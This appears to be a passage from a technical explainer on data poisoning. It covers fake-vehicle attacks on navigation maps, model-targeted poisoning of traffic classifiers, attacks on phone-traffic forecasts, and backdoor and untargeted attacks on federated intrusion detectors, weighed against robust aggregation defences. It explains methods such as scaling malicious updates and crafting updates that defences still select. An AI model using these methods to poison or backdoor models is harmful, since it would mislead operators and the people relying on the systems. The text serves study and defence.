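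An organiser who detects an attack but can't identify the false accounts has to collect the data again or repair the estimates. The repair methods adjust the estimated shares so that none is negative and they add up to 100%. A method that statisticians had developed for ordinary noise worked about as well as one designed to counter poisoning. Li and colleagues also introduced a method that corrects only the small counts, where noise does the most harm, and leaves the large ones in proportion. This method was usually among the most accurate.

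The repairs also affected the two kinds of damage differently. Under the adaptive attack, simply rescaling all the estimates was the method that removed most of the promoted items' false popularity. It did not give the most accurate estimates overall, because it also shrank the counts of items that really were popular. Whether an organiser would choose it therefore depends on whether they judge it by the attacker's gain or by the accuracy of the whole list.

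## Case: traffic predictions learned from contributed data

A navigation app sends its operator the phone's position at regular intervals. The operator uses successive positions to work out how fast traffic is moving, colours the live map accordingly and stores the speeds. Connected cars supply similar data. The stored speeds can then be used to train models that predict, for example, how fast traffic on a road will move at 8 a.m. next Monday. Contributors supply data just by moving, so anyone who can fake movement can feed false speeds into the system.

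### Errors with a direction

A predicted speed is too high or too low by some amount, and the two goals treat that error differently. Let $v_r$ be the true speed on road $r$ and $\hat v_r(P)$ the prediction after the attacker has contributed the data $P$. With $R$ roads, an availability attacker seeks

$$\max_P \; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \big(\hat v_r(P) - v_r\big)^2,$$

while a targeted attacker picks one road $r^*$ and a speed $c$ and seeks

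$$\min_P \; \big(\hat v_{r^*}(P) - c\big)^2,$$

preferably without disturbing the other roads. Suppose a street flows at 40 km/h, and a resident who wants less traffic tries to make the model predict 15. If the poison pushes the prediction to 65 instead, the error is also 25 km/h. An availability attacker would be equally pleased with either error, but the resident would get more cars.

The mean squared error, the usual measure of a predictor's quality, doesn't distinguish an availability attack from a targeted one. It is 25 whether an availability attack makes the predictions for all 100 roads in a district wrong by 5 km/h, or a targeted attack makes one road's prediction wrong by 50 km/h and leaves the other 99 exactly right.

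### Jams without cars

In *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin and turned green streets red on Google Maps. The New Daily's *Berlin artist uses handcart full of smartphones to trick Google Maps* (2020) adds that Weckert had searched for directions on every phone and that the route included the street outside Google's office. The phones really were moving along the street at walking pace, so Weckert did not forge any data, but Google's software counted them as cars. This was a targeted attack, because Weckert chose the streets and the direction of the error. Vice's *This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps Using a Red Wagon* quotes Weckert as saying that the diverted cars could cause a real jam elsewhere, but none of these accounts reports how many cars were diverted.

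Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) had already shown in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* that an attacker doesn't need the phones. They wrote software that posed as vehicles on Waze, a navigation app with about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. They tested it on empty rural roads in the middle of the night and stopped if a real user came near. With no real drivers around, one slow virtual car was always enough to create a jam on the map, and a single server could run 1,000 virtual cars.

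Where honest drivers are present, the outcome depends on how Waze combines conflicting speeds. The researchers inferred the rule by sending groups of slow and fast virtual cars down the same road:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{maj}}\, S_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}\, \bar S}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{maj}}$ and $S_{\text{maj}}$ are the number and speed of the cars in the larger group, $N_{\text{min}}$ is the number in the smaller group, and $\bar S$ is the plain average speed of all the cars. On a highway with a 65 mph limit, Waze displayed a jam when $S$ fell below 40 mph. Suppose three honest drivers pass at 65 mph and two false cars at 15 mph. The plain average is 45 mph and the rule gives 57 mph, so no jam appears. With three false cars and two honest ones, the plain average is 35 mph and the rule gives 23 mph, so a jam appears. Giving the majority extra weight protects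 the map against a few odd readings but helps an attacker who can supply the majority, much as reliability weighting helped the disguised workers in the trivia experiment.

These false live inputs have only a temporary effect. A false jam on Waze lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by, and 2 to 5 minutes once the combined speed returned to normal. The attack would become data poisoning only if the operator stored the false speeds and trained a model on them, which neither Weckert nor the Waze researchers tested. One false jam would probably do little. If a model predicts Monday's 8 a.m. speed by averaging a year of Mondays, and one of the 52 shows 10 km/h instead of 40, the prediction falls by about 0.6 km/h. To have a larger effect, an attacker has to repeat the false report many times or find the few records that influence the model most.

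### Steering a model to chosen parameters

*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find those records. ("ITS" stands for intelligent transportation systems.) The attacker specifies the parameters that the victim's model should have after training, known as the target model, rather than a wrong output or a level of error. The attacker then looks for small changes to the training data that produce those parameters.

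Let $\bar x$ be the original data, $x$ the altered data, $S(x)$ the parameters that training produces from $x$, and $y^*$ the target parameters. The attacker solves

$$\min_x \; G(x) = \|S(x) - y^*\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \bar x\| \le \delta, \quad x \in X.$$

The first limit, $\delta$, keeps the total change small enough to go unnoticed. The second, $X$, keeps the altered records physically possible, for example by ruling out speeds no car could reach. The attacker has white-box knowledge.

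Earlier attacks usually followed the gradient, which gives the rate at which $G$ changes as each data point moves. But transport models often have constraints, such as the shortest and longest green phase of a traffic light, and when the parameters reach one of these limits, the gradient may not exist. The paper illustrates this with a toy model whose trained parameter is $|x|$ and an attacker who wants to increase $x + 2|x|$, starting from $x = 0$. Moving $x$ to 0.1 gives 0.3, while moving it to −0.1 gives 0.1. The function has a corner at zero and therefore no gradient there, but the attacker can still compare the one-sided rates of change, called semi-derivatives. These are 3 for a move to the right and 1 for a move to the left, so the attacker moves right.

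The algorithm estimates how strongly each data point affects the model, then moves the most influential point in the direction that brings the model closest to the target. It retrains the model and repeats these steps until it stops making progress or reaches a limit.

The paper also proves that a version of this procedure converges. If $x^k$ is the data after $k$ rounds and $x^*$ is data that produces the target model exactly, then

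$$G(x^k) - G(x^*) \le \Big(1 - \frac{\sigma}{L}\Big)^k \big(G(\bar x) - G(x^*)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a lower bound on how sharply $G$ curves upwards and $L$ is an upper bound. (The theorem as printed has the terms of both differences reversed, but the proof in the appendix gives this form.) If $\sigma/L$ is 0.1, at most 1% of the original squared distance remains after 44 rounds.

The proof makes demanding assumptions. The target must be attainable, meaning that some permitted change to the data produces it, and the theorem offers no way to check this in advance. Training must have a single solution that doesn't change abruptly when the data change slightly. $G$ must also curve upwards in every direction the data can move. The paper considers this last condition met because $G$ is a squared distance. But a squared distance curves upwards as a function of the model's parameters, and it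 doesn't follow that $G$ curves upwards as a function of the data, which the proof requires.

The paper's experiment appears to violate the condition. It uses a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Only the data points near the boundary determine its position, so a small move of a distant point doesn't change the boundary, and $G$ is flat in that direction. The proof also allows all the data to move together in the best joint direction, whereas the algorithm moves one point at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the convergence observed in the experiment.

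The paper tests the attack on only one application, which predicts whether a car will change lanes from its sideways speed and its distance to the car in front. The data come from recorded trajectories on a US highway. Before the attack, the classifier detected 93% of lane changes and raised no false alarms. It gave the two features weights of −7.64 and −13.34, which the attacker aimed to make equal. The attack succeeded after slightly altering four data points, while a gradient-based attack stalled after a few rounds. Wang and colleagues measured only the change in weights, not how many lane changes the poisoned classifier missed, so the harm to drivers is unknown. They leave neural networks to future work because training a network can produce many different solutions.

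Steering a model to chosen parameters can serve either an availability attack or a targeted attack. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proved convergence for a class of simpler models and noted that the target model can encode whatever the attacker wants. A target model with high error everywhere produces an availability attack, while one that misjudges only trucks from one company produces a targeted attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied the method for the availability goal and derived a threshold for when poisoning can reach given parameters, a limit that the earlier result did not have. Steering a lane-change classifier to equal weights fits neither goal well, because it will change the output for some cars near the decision boundary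 without the attacker having chosen the cars or the outputs.

### Longer queues and misjudged trucks

*Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers two more applications, one for each kind of objective. The first is a model that estimates the queue at a traffic light. Cars that arrive later in a signal cycle generally wait less, so the model fits a straight line to the delays and measures queue length by the point where the line reaches zero. If the line starts at a delay of 40 seconds and falls by one second for each second of arrival time, it reaches zero at 40 seconds. If poisoned data reduces that fall to 0.8 seconds, the line reaches zero at 50 seconds, and the estimated queue is 25% longer.

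The attacker tried to make the error in the queue estimate as large as possible, but could change a car's recorded times only slightly and had to keep plausible gaps to its neighbours. The cars at the front and back of the queue had the most influence, as the end points of a fitted line usually do. The model accepted only slopes that matched a realistic rate of cars leaving the queue. The attack reached this limit in the 13th round. After that, the attacker could only shift the line sideways, and the damage grew more slowly.

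The attack increased total delay by 8% on average in medium traffic and by 15% in heavy traffic at a simulated junction whose lights responded to the estimated queues. It had no effect in light traffic, where no queue formed. Three methods designed to fit a line despite bad data (Huber regression, RANSAC and TRIM) failed to correct the estimates. The model fits a new line in every signal cycle, so each poisoned line affects only one cycle, and the attacker has to keep tampering to cause lasting delay.

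The second target was a support vector machine that distinguishes trucks from cars by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary. It relied mainly on acceleration. The attacker again aimed for equal weights and had to alter six points. Adding false vehicles instead of altering real ones took nine points with this method and four with the method of Suya and colleagues. Standard anomaly detectors found all four of those points but none of the nine.

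The two goals were tested on different models, so the results don't show which is harder. Wang and colleagues note that the attacker could also have aimed for a particular queue length, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but they didn't run that experiment.

### A deep predictor of phone traffic

The best-documented attack on a deep traffic predictor concerns mobile phone traffic, not road traffic. In *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li (2022) studied neural networks that forecast the volume of text messages, calls and internet data at base stations so that the operator can prevent congestion. They used real records from Telecom Italia for 100 areas in Milan and 100 in Trentino, treated each area as a base station, and made 20 of each 100 malicious. They aimed only to attack availability.

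The attacker here knows much less than the one in the lane-change study. Each malicious station has access only to its own data and doesn't cooperate with the others. In the first scenario, the stations send their records to a central server for training, and a malicious station may alter each value by up to 20% of the range of its data. The table shows the mean squared error on test data for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

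| | Milan, texts | Milan, calls | Milan, internet | Trentino, texts | Trentino, calls | Trentino, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 2.01 | 0.67 | 3.85 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 3.60 | 1.14 | 6.40 |
| Attack, records far from the average removed | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 6.19 | 2.62 | 8.81 |
| Attack, records with large jumps removed | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2.43 | 1.54 | 3.11 |

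The attack raised the error by between 66% and 240%. Removing the records furthest from the average, a common defence, raised the error further in five of the six cases because it discarded many legitimate records. Zheng and Li proposed removing the records with the largest jumps between successive readings, since real traffic seldom changes abruptly. This usually brought the error close to its original level, but it failed on calls in Trentino, where the error was higher than with no defence. The server has to decide how many records to remove, and in the experiment it removed a share equal to the true share of malicious stations. The experiment did not test an attack redesigned to avoid jumps, and an attacker who wants one station's forecast to be slightly too high every evening may be able to achieve this without them.

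In the second scenario, the stations use federated learning, so a malicious station can send an enormous update in a harmful direction. This raised the error for internet traffic in Milan from 0.11 to 35 million. An operator would notice this at once and could restore an older model, so the smaller increases in the table may do more harm in practice.

Robust aggregation alone didn't help much. The server picked 10 of the 100 stations at random in each round, so on average two were malicious, and a rule such as the median can tolerate two. But over 100 rounds, the chance that at least one round included five or more malicious stations was above 90%, and one such round was enough to ruin the model. Rejecting unusually large updates was far more effective. Combined with Multi-Krum, a rule that favours updates close to one another, it kept the error for Milan's internet traffic at 0.12, even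 though the attackers had shrunk their updates to pass the size check. For texts in Trentino, the error under the same combination rose from 2.23 before the attack to 4.25. Some of that increase may come from the defence, which also discards useful honest updates.

### One person, many vehicles

Sybil accounts make all these attacks easier. *A Sybil-Resistant Truth Discovery Framework for Mobile Crowdsensing* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three honest people measure Wi-Fi strength at four places, and an attacker uses three accounts to report a strong signal of −50 dBm at every place except the second. The truth discovery algorithm CRH then moves its estimate from −84 to −56 dBm at the first place and from −73 to −55 dBm at the fourth. Its estimate for the second place also shifts, from −82 to −86 dBm, because the false accounts change how much weight CRH gives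 the honest people's data. A targeted attack can therefore cause errors that the attacker didn't intend.

Their defence groups accounts that probably belong to the same person and counts each group as one contributor. Each group's initial weight is one minus its share of the accounts that reported on the place. At the first place, the attacker has three of the five accounts, which together get a weight of 0.4, while the two honest accounts get 0.8 each. CRH then starts from an estimate of about −73 dBm and applies its usual reliability weighting.

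Lin and colleagues tested three ways of forming the groups:

- **Device fingerprints** use tiny manufacturing flaws in a phone's motion sensors, which distort its readings in a characteristic way.
- **Task sets** link accounts that reported on nearly the same places.
- **Trajectories** link accounts that visited similar places at similar times.

In a small field test, eight honest volunteers and two attackers, who had five accounts each, walked between ten places and measured Wi-Fi. Grouping accounts by phone fingerprint, task set or trajectory gave smaller errors than plain CRH in every setting, and trajectories worked best. Fingerprints often confused phones of the same model, and they can't link accounts on different phones. Task sets can group an honest person with the attacker because both went to the same places. Trajectories can be used to catch an attacker who carries several phones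 along one route, but not one who pays several people to walk different routes. The tests also assumed that attackers can't falsify timestamps or tamper with their phones.

Grouping phones by trajectory would probably have made Weckert's 99 phones count as one slow vehicle. But it could also hide real jams, because cars stuck in the same queue travel the same route at nearly the same time.

The Waze researchers proposed checking which phones are physically near each other instead. The server tells one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and a second phone confirms that it is nearby by sending the code back to the server. In tests with two cars driving at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when they were less than 80 metres apart. Over months, these meetings link phones into a network. Virtual cars can't meet real ones, so they connect to the rest of the network only through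 phones that the attacker physically carries around.

An algorithm called SybilRank then starts short random walks through this network from a few trusted points, such as a hotel's Wi-Fi. A walk seldom crosses the few links to the false cars, so they receive low trust scores. Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest users and 1,000 false cars. When the attacker carried one real phone, the AUC stayed above 0.983, even after that phone had 50,000 links to honest users. The AUC was 0.90 for a group of 20 false cars. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to bring detection of the 1,000 cars down to chance. The researchers warn that the figures for a real city could differ, because they generated the network of meetings from a mathematical model.

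They considered even 100 phones expensive for an attacker, but Weckert collected 99. A phone in a handcart would pass the proximity test because it is near the other phones on the street. The test limits how many false vehicles an attacker can create per real device, but it doesn't detect whether the device is in a car or whether its owner is driving slowly on purpose.

Data that contributors don't control can help with this. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, a University of Washington dissertation, found that a simple anomaly detector could defend effectively against attacks on queue estimates and against false GPS positions when it also had secure data from roadside equipment. A roadside sensor would have counted few cars on Weckert's streets, no matter how many phones passed it. This defence works only on roads with such equipment, and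 only if the attacker can't tamper with it.

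## Case: an intrusion detector trained across many IoT gateways

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm at signs of an attack, for example when a camera starts scanning thousands of addresses for other devices to infect. A gateway is a good place to run one because it handles all of a building's traffic. But traffic from a single building contains few attacks to train on, and the owner may not want to share records of who was online and when. Federated learning lets many gateways train one detector without sharing their records.

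The phone base stations in the previous case trained a forecasting model in the same way, and a few very large malicious updates were enough to make it useless. An intrusion detector also attracts targeted attackers. Someone who controls a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, would rather have a working detector that overlooks their traffic than a useless one.

### One round of training

Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, trained an intrusion detector on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine commercial IoT devices deliberately infected with the malware families Mirai and BASHLITE. Each record describes a piece of traffic with 115 statistics. The team used a reduced version of the dataset, with 90,000 benign and 80,000 malicious records, and simulated 20 gateways with up to 1,000 records each.

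A round starts when the server sends the current parameters, $\theta^t$, to the gateways. Gateway $k$ trains its copy on its own labelled records, ends up with slightly different parameters $\theta_k$, and sends back the difference, $\Delta_k = \theta_k - \theta^t$. This difference is its update. The server averages the updates from the $n$ gateways that took part and moves the shared model in that direction:

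$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how far the model moves. Soomro and colleagues ran 50 such rounds, and all 20 gateways took part in each. A server with thousands or millions of devices can't wait for all of them, so it picks a random sample every round, a practice called client sampling.

The server never sees the records, so it can't check whether a gateway labelled them honestly, or trained on them at all. An infected camera behind an honest gateway may also influence the model, since the gateway trains on the camera's traffic.

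### Ruining the detector or opening one gap in it

The untargeted attacker sends updates that point away from the honest updates that would improve the detector. The targeted attacker trains a copy of the detector that handles most traffic correctly but labels one kind of malicious traffic as benign. A backdoored copy mislabels that traffic only when it contains a trigger, such as an unusual sequence of packet sizes. Averaging divides each gateway's update by $n$, so some backdoor attackers multiply theirs by $n$. If the honest updates are small, the shared model then becomes almost exactly the attacker's copy.

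Soomro and colleagues tested both goals with half the gateways under the attacker's control. In the targeted attack, the attacker wanted the detector to mistake class 9 for class 11. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the classes, this means passing one type of BASHLITE traffic as benign. Without any defence, the results were:

| Data on the gateways | Attack | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
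|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Untargeted | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Uneven | Targeted | 94% | 1.5% |
| Even | Untargeted | 52% | 58% |
| Even | Targeted | 60% | 4.9% |

"Uneven" means that the gateways held different mixtures of traffic, as real ones do. On uneven data, the targeted attack left a detector that was 94% accurate but missed nearly all the traffic the attacker targeted. On even data, the same attack was much easier to notice because the detector's accuracy was only 60%, compared with 53% for one that labelled everything benign.

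An operator doesn't always notice an untargeted attack either. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the operator of a new service has no earlier accuracy to compare with. If training without an attack would have reached 85% accuracy and an attacker holds the model at 80%, the operator may well conclude that 80% is the best the model can do.

### Rules that limit extreme updates

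Suppose five gateways send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for one parameter, and the 100 comes from an attacker. The attacker's update raises the mean to 20.8, but the median is still 1.0. Combining updates with a rule like the median is called robust aggregation because a few extreme updates can't move the result far.

Now suppose that no gateway is malicious and the fifth sends a 3 that reflects its real traffic. It may serve a hospital with unusual equipment, or it may be the only one that has encountered a new botnet. The median is still 1.0, so the 3 has no more effect than the malicious 100 did, even though the other gateways could have learned most from this update.

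Other rules make different compromises. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Norm clipping shortens any update whose overall length (its norm) exceeds a limit, and then takes the ordinary mean. Krum, a similarity filter, selects the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the others. In the example, they give:

| Rule | Fifth update is 100 | Fifth update is 3 |
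|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Norm clipping with a limit of 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Clipping is the only one of the four methods that lets the unusual gateway noticeably change the result, and it gives the attacker exactly the same influence.

Researchers designed the median, the trimmed mean and Krum mainly against untargeted attacks and faulty devices, and proposed norm clipping against backdoors because it cancels the multiplication by $n$. Later similarity filters address both kinds of attack, provided malicious updates look different from honest ones. FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the largest group, clips it and adds noise. FoolsGold instead gives less weight to updates that are too alike, since Sybil accounts working for one attacker tend to send similar ones. With FLTrust,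 the server trains its own model on a small set of clean data and ignores updates that point away from its own update.

These rules can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured this on handwriting from 3,550 people, with each person counted as one device. Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, norm clipping 73.3%, the trimmed mean 70.8%, Krum 68.2% and the median only 54.1%. In rounds without an attacker, FLAME rejected 39.3% of the updates. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. On unevenly divided photographs, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the median lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and the trimmed mean did not lower it, while Krum lowered it from 86.6% to 46.9%. These average accuracies don't show how the loss is spread, and it is probably largest for the people and buildings that differ most from the rest.

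### An auditor for the gateways

Soomro and colleagues tried to tell unusual gateways from malicious ones by following them over time. In their system, a trusted auditor fits a statistical model to the updates, groups them into clusters and measures how far each lies from the centre of its cluster. The auditor also records how much this distance changes between rounds. An honest hospital gateway should be unusual in the same way each round, so its distance should stay steady. The auditor accepts, downweights or rejects an update depending on its size, its distance and how steady that distance has been.

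Under the attacks in the earlier table, this system kept overall accuracy at or above 96.7% and accuracy on the target class at or above 98.9%. These are very good figures for a network with ten honest and ten malicious gateways. Because neither group is a majority, statistics from a single round can't show which half is honest, so the auditor must get this information from elsewhere. One passage of the paper describes training the auditor on updates already labelled benign or malicious, but another states that it needs no labelled attacks.

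The attackers in the tests were also fairly easy to defend against, because Soomro and colleagues excluded adaptive attackers and attackers who work together. An attacker who knew about the steadiness check could send a slightly harmful update in the same direction every round and look like the hospital. The comparison with rival detectors is also weak, because the published training curves are synthetic and drawn to end at each method's reported accuracy.

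One of the older rules, the trimmed mean, did surprisingly badly in a test where half the gateways held only benign traffic and half held only attacks. When attackers relabelled malicious traffic as benign, plain averaging kept 92.6% accuracy, but the trimmed mean fell to 53.1% and caught no attacks. When they relabelled benign traffic as malicious, averaging kept 98.6% and the trimmed mean fell to 46.4%. About 46.4% of the records in the dataset are malicious, so the detector trained with the trimmed mean was apparently flagging all traffic as malicious.

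A simplified case shows how a robust aggregation rule can do worse than a plain mean. Suppose the ten gateways with benign traffic push a parameter to −1, towards "benign", and the ten with attacks push it to +1. The mean is 0. Three of the gateways with benign traffic then flip their labels and push to +1 as well, which raises the mean to 0.3. A trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest values gives 0.6, and the median gives 1. Trimming doubled the effect of the attack because it removed five of the seven honest gateways still pushing to −1.

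Averaging did well only against false labels. When the attackers scaled up their updates, its accuracy fell to 46.4%, while the auditor's system kept 98.2%.

### How many devices an attacker can control

Studies in this field often assume that an attacker controls half of all devices, which is probably rare in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the literature with systems in actual use. Two of them worked at Google, which trains its phone keyboard by federated learning. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. For a keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones.

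They considered at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and at most 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder because the attacker has to break into each device, alter its software, and keep that software up to date as the training program changes. Anyone with such access to millions of phones could make more money from stolen passwords or ransomware.

With these shares, even plain averaging kept most of its accuracy. On the handwriting task, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning lowered it to 73.4%, a substantial loss when only one device in 10,000 is compromised. Simple defences removed most of the damage. With 1% of devices compromised, robust rules lost less than one percentage point in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as much more complex methods. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also very effective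 against data poisoning. All of these results concern untargeted attacks.

The percentages don't transfer easily to gateways. In a company with 20 of them, one compromised gateway is 5%, and it takes part in every round. In a system with a million gateways, 0.01% is 100 gateways. If the server samples 50 gateways a round, a compromised one appears in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought model poisoning unlikely in small federations because they had in mind banks and hospitals, which have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. Many IoT gateways have neither. Gateways from one manufacturer also tend to run the same software, so a single flaw could expose a large share of them at once.

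*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) challenges a different part of the argument with an attack in which infected devices work alone. Earlier attackers coordinated their devices in every round, which requires a command server that defenders can find and shut down. In the new attack, malware spreads silently, and each infected device calculates an honest update and then shifts it in the opposite direction. To avoid standing out, the device limits the shift to roughly the shared model's usual change between rounds, which every device can observe.

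With 20% of devices infected, this attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 12.2 percentage points against the median, 15.2 against the trimmed mean and 79.2 against FLAME. Only FLTrust, which keeps clean data on the server, limited the loss to 7.4 points. The attack also defeated the other defences in a simulation where the server sampled 1% of 50,000 devices per round.

These results don't contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because 20% is 200 times the share they considered realistic for data poisoning and 2,000 times their limit for model poisoning. Mouri and colleagues removed the need for coordination, but the attacker still has to break into 10,000 of the 50,000 devices and alter the training on each. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware has spread this widely before. It is not known whether it could do so among gateways that take part in federated training, and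 nobody has measured how many such gateways are compromised today.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions, with every device taking part in each round. The table gives results on handwritten digits, averaged over even and uneven data. The middle column shows accuracy under untargeted attacks, where higher is better for the defender. The last column shows the success rate of backdoors and other targeted attacks, where lower is better.

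| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks | Success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Norm clipping raised accuracy under untargeted attacks by 15.5 points but did almost nothing against targeted ones. Krum was slightly worse than no defence against untargeted attacks but cut the success of targeted attacks by more than half. An operator who tested defences against only one type of attack would choose the wrong rule for the other. This difference also explains why Shejwalkar and colleagues could recommend norm clipping while researchers who study backdoors reject it.

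Dao and colleagues studied only backdoors, with 10% of devices compromised and random client sampling, and their results for Krum are less encouraging. In one test on photographs, attackers poisoned the model a little each time the server selected them. The backdoor succeeded on 5.1% of triggered images under Krum, 58.2% under plain averaging and 82.6% under the trimmed mean, which again did worse than no defence. In another test, all the attackers submitted greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The success rate was 0.8% under the trimmed mean and 75.8% under Krum. The enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum treated them as the consensus.

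Both tests had the same share of attackers, but the attackers differed in how often they took part and how large their updates were. A single score is therefore a poor measure of how well Krum or the trimmed mean works.

Client sampling also explains why studies disagree about the distributed backdoor attack, in which each attacker plants one fragment of a trigger and the fragments are later used together. Its inventors found it stronger than an ordinary backdoor. Dao and colleagues found it weaker, succeeding 37.8% of the time on photographs against 58.2% for the ordinary backdoor, and 0.2% against 65.2% on handwriting. The inventors had assumed that all the attackers took part in the same rounds. With random sampling, the fragments arrive at different times and honest updates partly erase them. When Dao and colleagues restored the original assumption, the attack became stronger again. Zhang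 and colleagues, whose devices all took part in every round, also ranked it among the strongest attacks. Their setup matches that of a company with 20 gateways, while a manufacturer with a million gateways is closer to the random sampling that Dao and colleagues tested.

Differences in the devices' data probably explain the conflicting results for FLTrust. It was the best defence in the table above and the only one to withstand Mouri and colleagues' attack. Yet when Soomro and colleagues relabelled benign traffic as malicious, accuracy with FLTrust fell to 46.4%. In the benchmark, the server's clean data resembled the devices' data. Soomro and colleagues used gateways whose data contained only benign traffic or only attacks, so even an honest gateway's update could easily conflict with the server's.

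Dao and colleagues left FLTrust out because they thought keeping clean data on the server was incompatible with the privacy that federated learning promises. That objection is weaker for an intrusion detector, because an operator can buy a few cameras and infect them in a laboratory, as the N-BaIoT researchers did, without using any customer's records. But traffic from nine laboratory devices may not represent a hospital's traffic, and the server would then treat the hospital's honest updates as suspect.

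The strongest backdoors in Dao and colleagues' tests used triggers that the attackers kept adjusting to the current model. On photographs, one of these reached a 100% success rate against almost every rule. Part of that success was ordinary evasion of a trained model, because the trigger already worked on up to 60% of images before any poisoning. The attackers could also set each pixel of the trigger freely, whereas someone sending malicious traffic has to produce real packets that still carry out the attack, and can control the 115 statistics only indirectly. None of the benchmarks tested such triggers on network traffic.

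### Too small to filter, too large to remove

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a theory of why single defences against backdoors fail. They describe an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

$$\delta = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{malicious}}] \big\|_2.$$

Filters and robust rules work best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out. A filter stops the backdoor when $\delta$ is above a threshold $\delta_1$, below which the malicious update looks like an honest one. The server can also fine-tune the finished model by retraining it briefly on clean data, which erases weakly planted backdoors. This works when $\delta$ is below a second threshold, $\delta_2$. A strongly planted backdoor survives unless the server retrains so much that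 the model loses its general accuracy.

If a filter stops deviations above $\delta_1 = 5$ and fine-tuning removes those below $\delta_2 = 3$, an attacker can still succeed with deviations between 3 and 5. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences leave no such gap, because $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

They tested this with an attacker who knows the defence and all its settings and sees every honest update before sending their own. The table gives the number of malicious devices, out of 20, that this attacker needed on a photograph task. Multi-Metrics is a filter that combines three distance measures. The median of means is like the grouped median that Fang and colleagues proposed for crowd-sensing, but with random groups.

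| Defence | Alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 |

Fine-tuning alone also failed against a single attacker. Krum failed with one device in 20 (5%) compromised, although it had stopped Dao and colleagues' repeated attacks with 10% compromised. It failed because Fenaux and colleagues' attacker knew enough to calculate the most harmful update that Krum would still select. The backdoor then succeeded on 97.3% of triggered images.

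The three successful combinations support the conjecture but don't prove it. The theory shows that an attack that is optimal against the filter is also optimal against the combination, but nobody has shown that the attacks in the experiment were optimal. "More than 8" means only that the success rate stayed below 50% with eight attackers. The rate was 13.7% for FLAME, 26.9% for Krum and 35.5% for Multi-Metrics. At the Multi-Metrics rate, a botnet operator's traffic still passes about one time in three, and the operator can try again after a failure.

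The protection also lowered accuracy to between 74.9% and 79.6%, compared with about 83% to 85% for the undefended model. The server needed 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than one device held.

### Updates that the server can't read

All these filters need access to each device's update, but an update can reveal the records used to compute it. Soomro and colleagues tried to reconstruct training records from unprotected updates, and the results scored 0.78 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Secure aggregation prevents this by ensuring that the server can compute only the sum of the updates.

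One method uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose gateways A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 100. A and B secretly agree on the number 40, which A adds to its update and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 7, and B and C with 25. The server receives 48 from A, −13.9 from B and 68 from C. These add up to 102.1, the correct total, but the server can't tell from them that C is the attacker. It can calculate the mean, but it can't sort the updates to find a median or compare them as Krum and FLAME do. Adding privacy noise to each update would leave the updates visible but blur the differences that a filter relies on.

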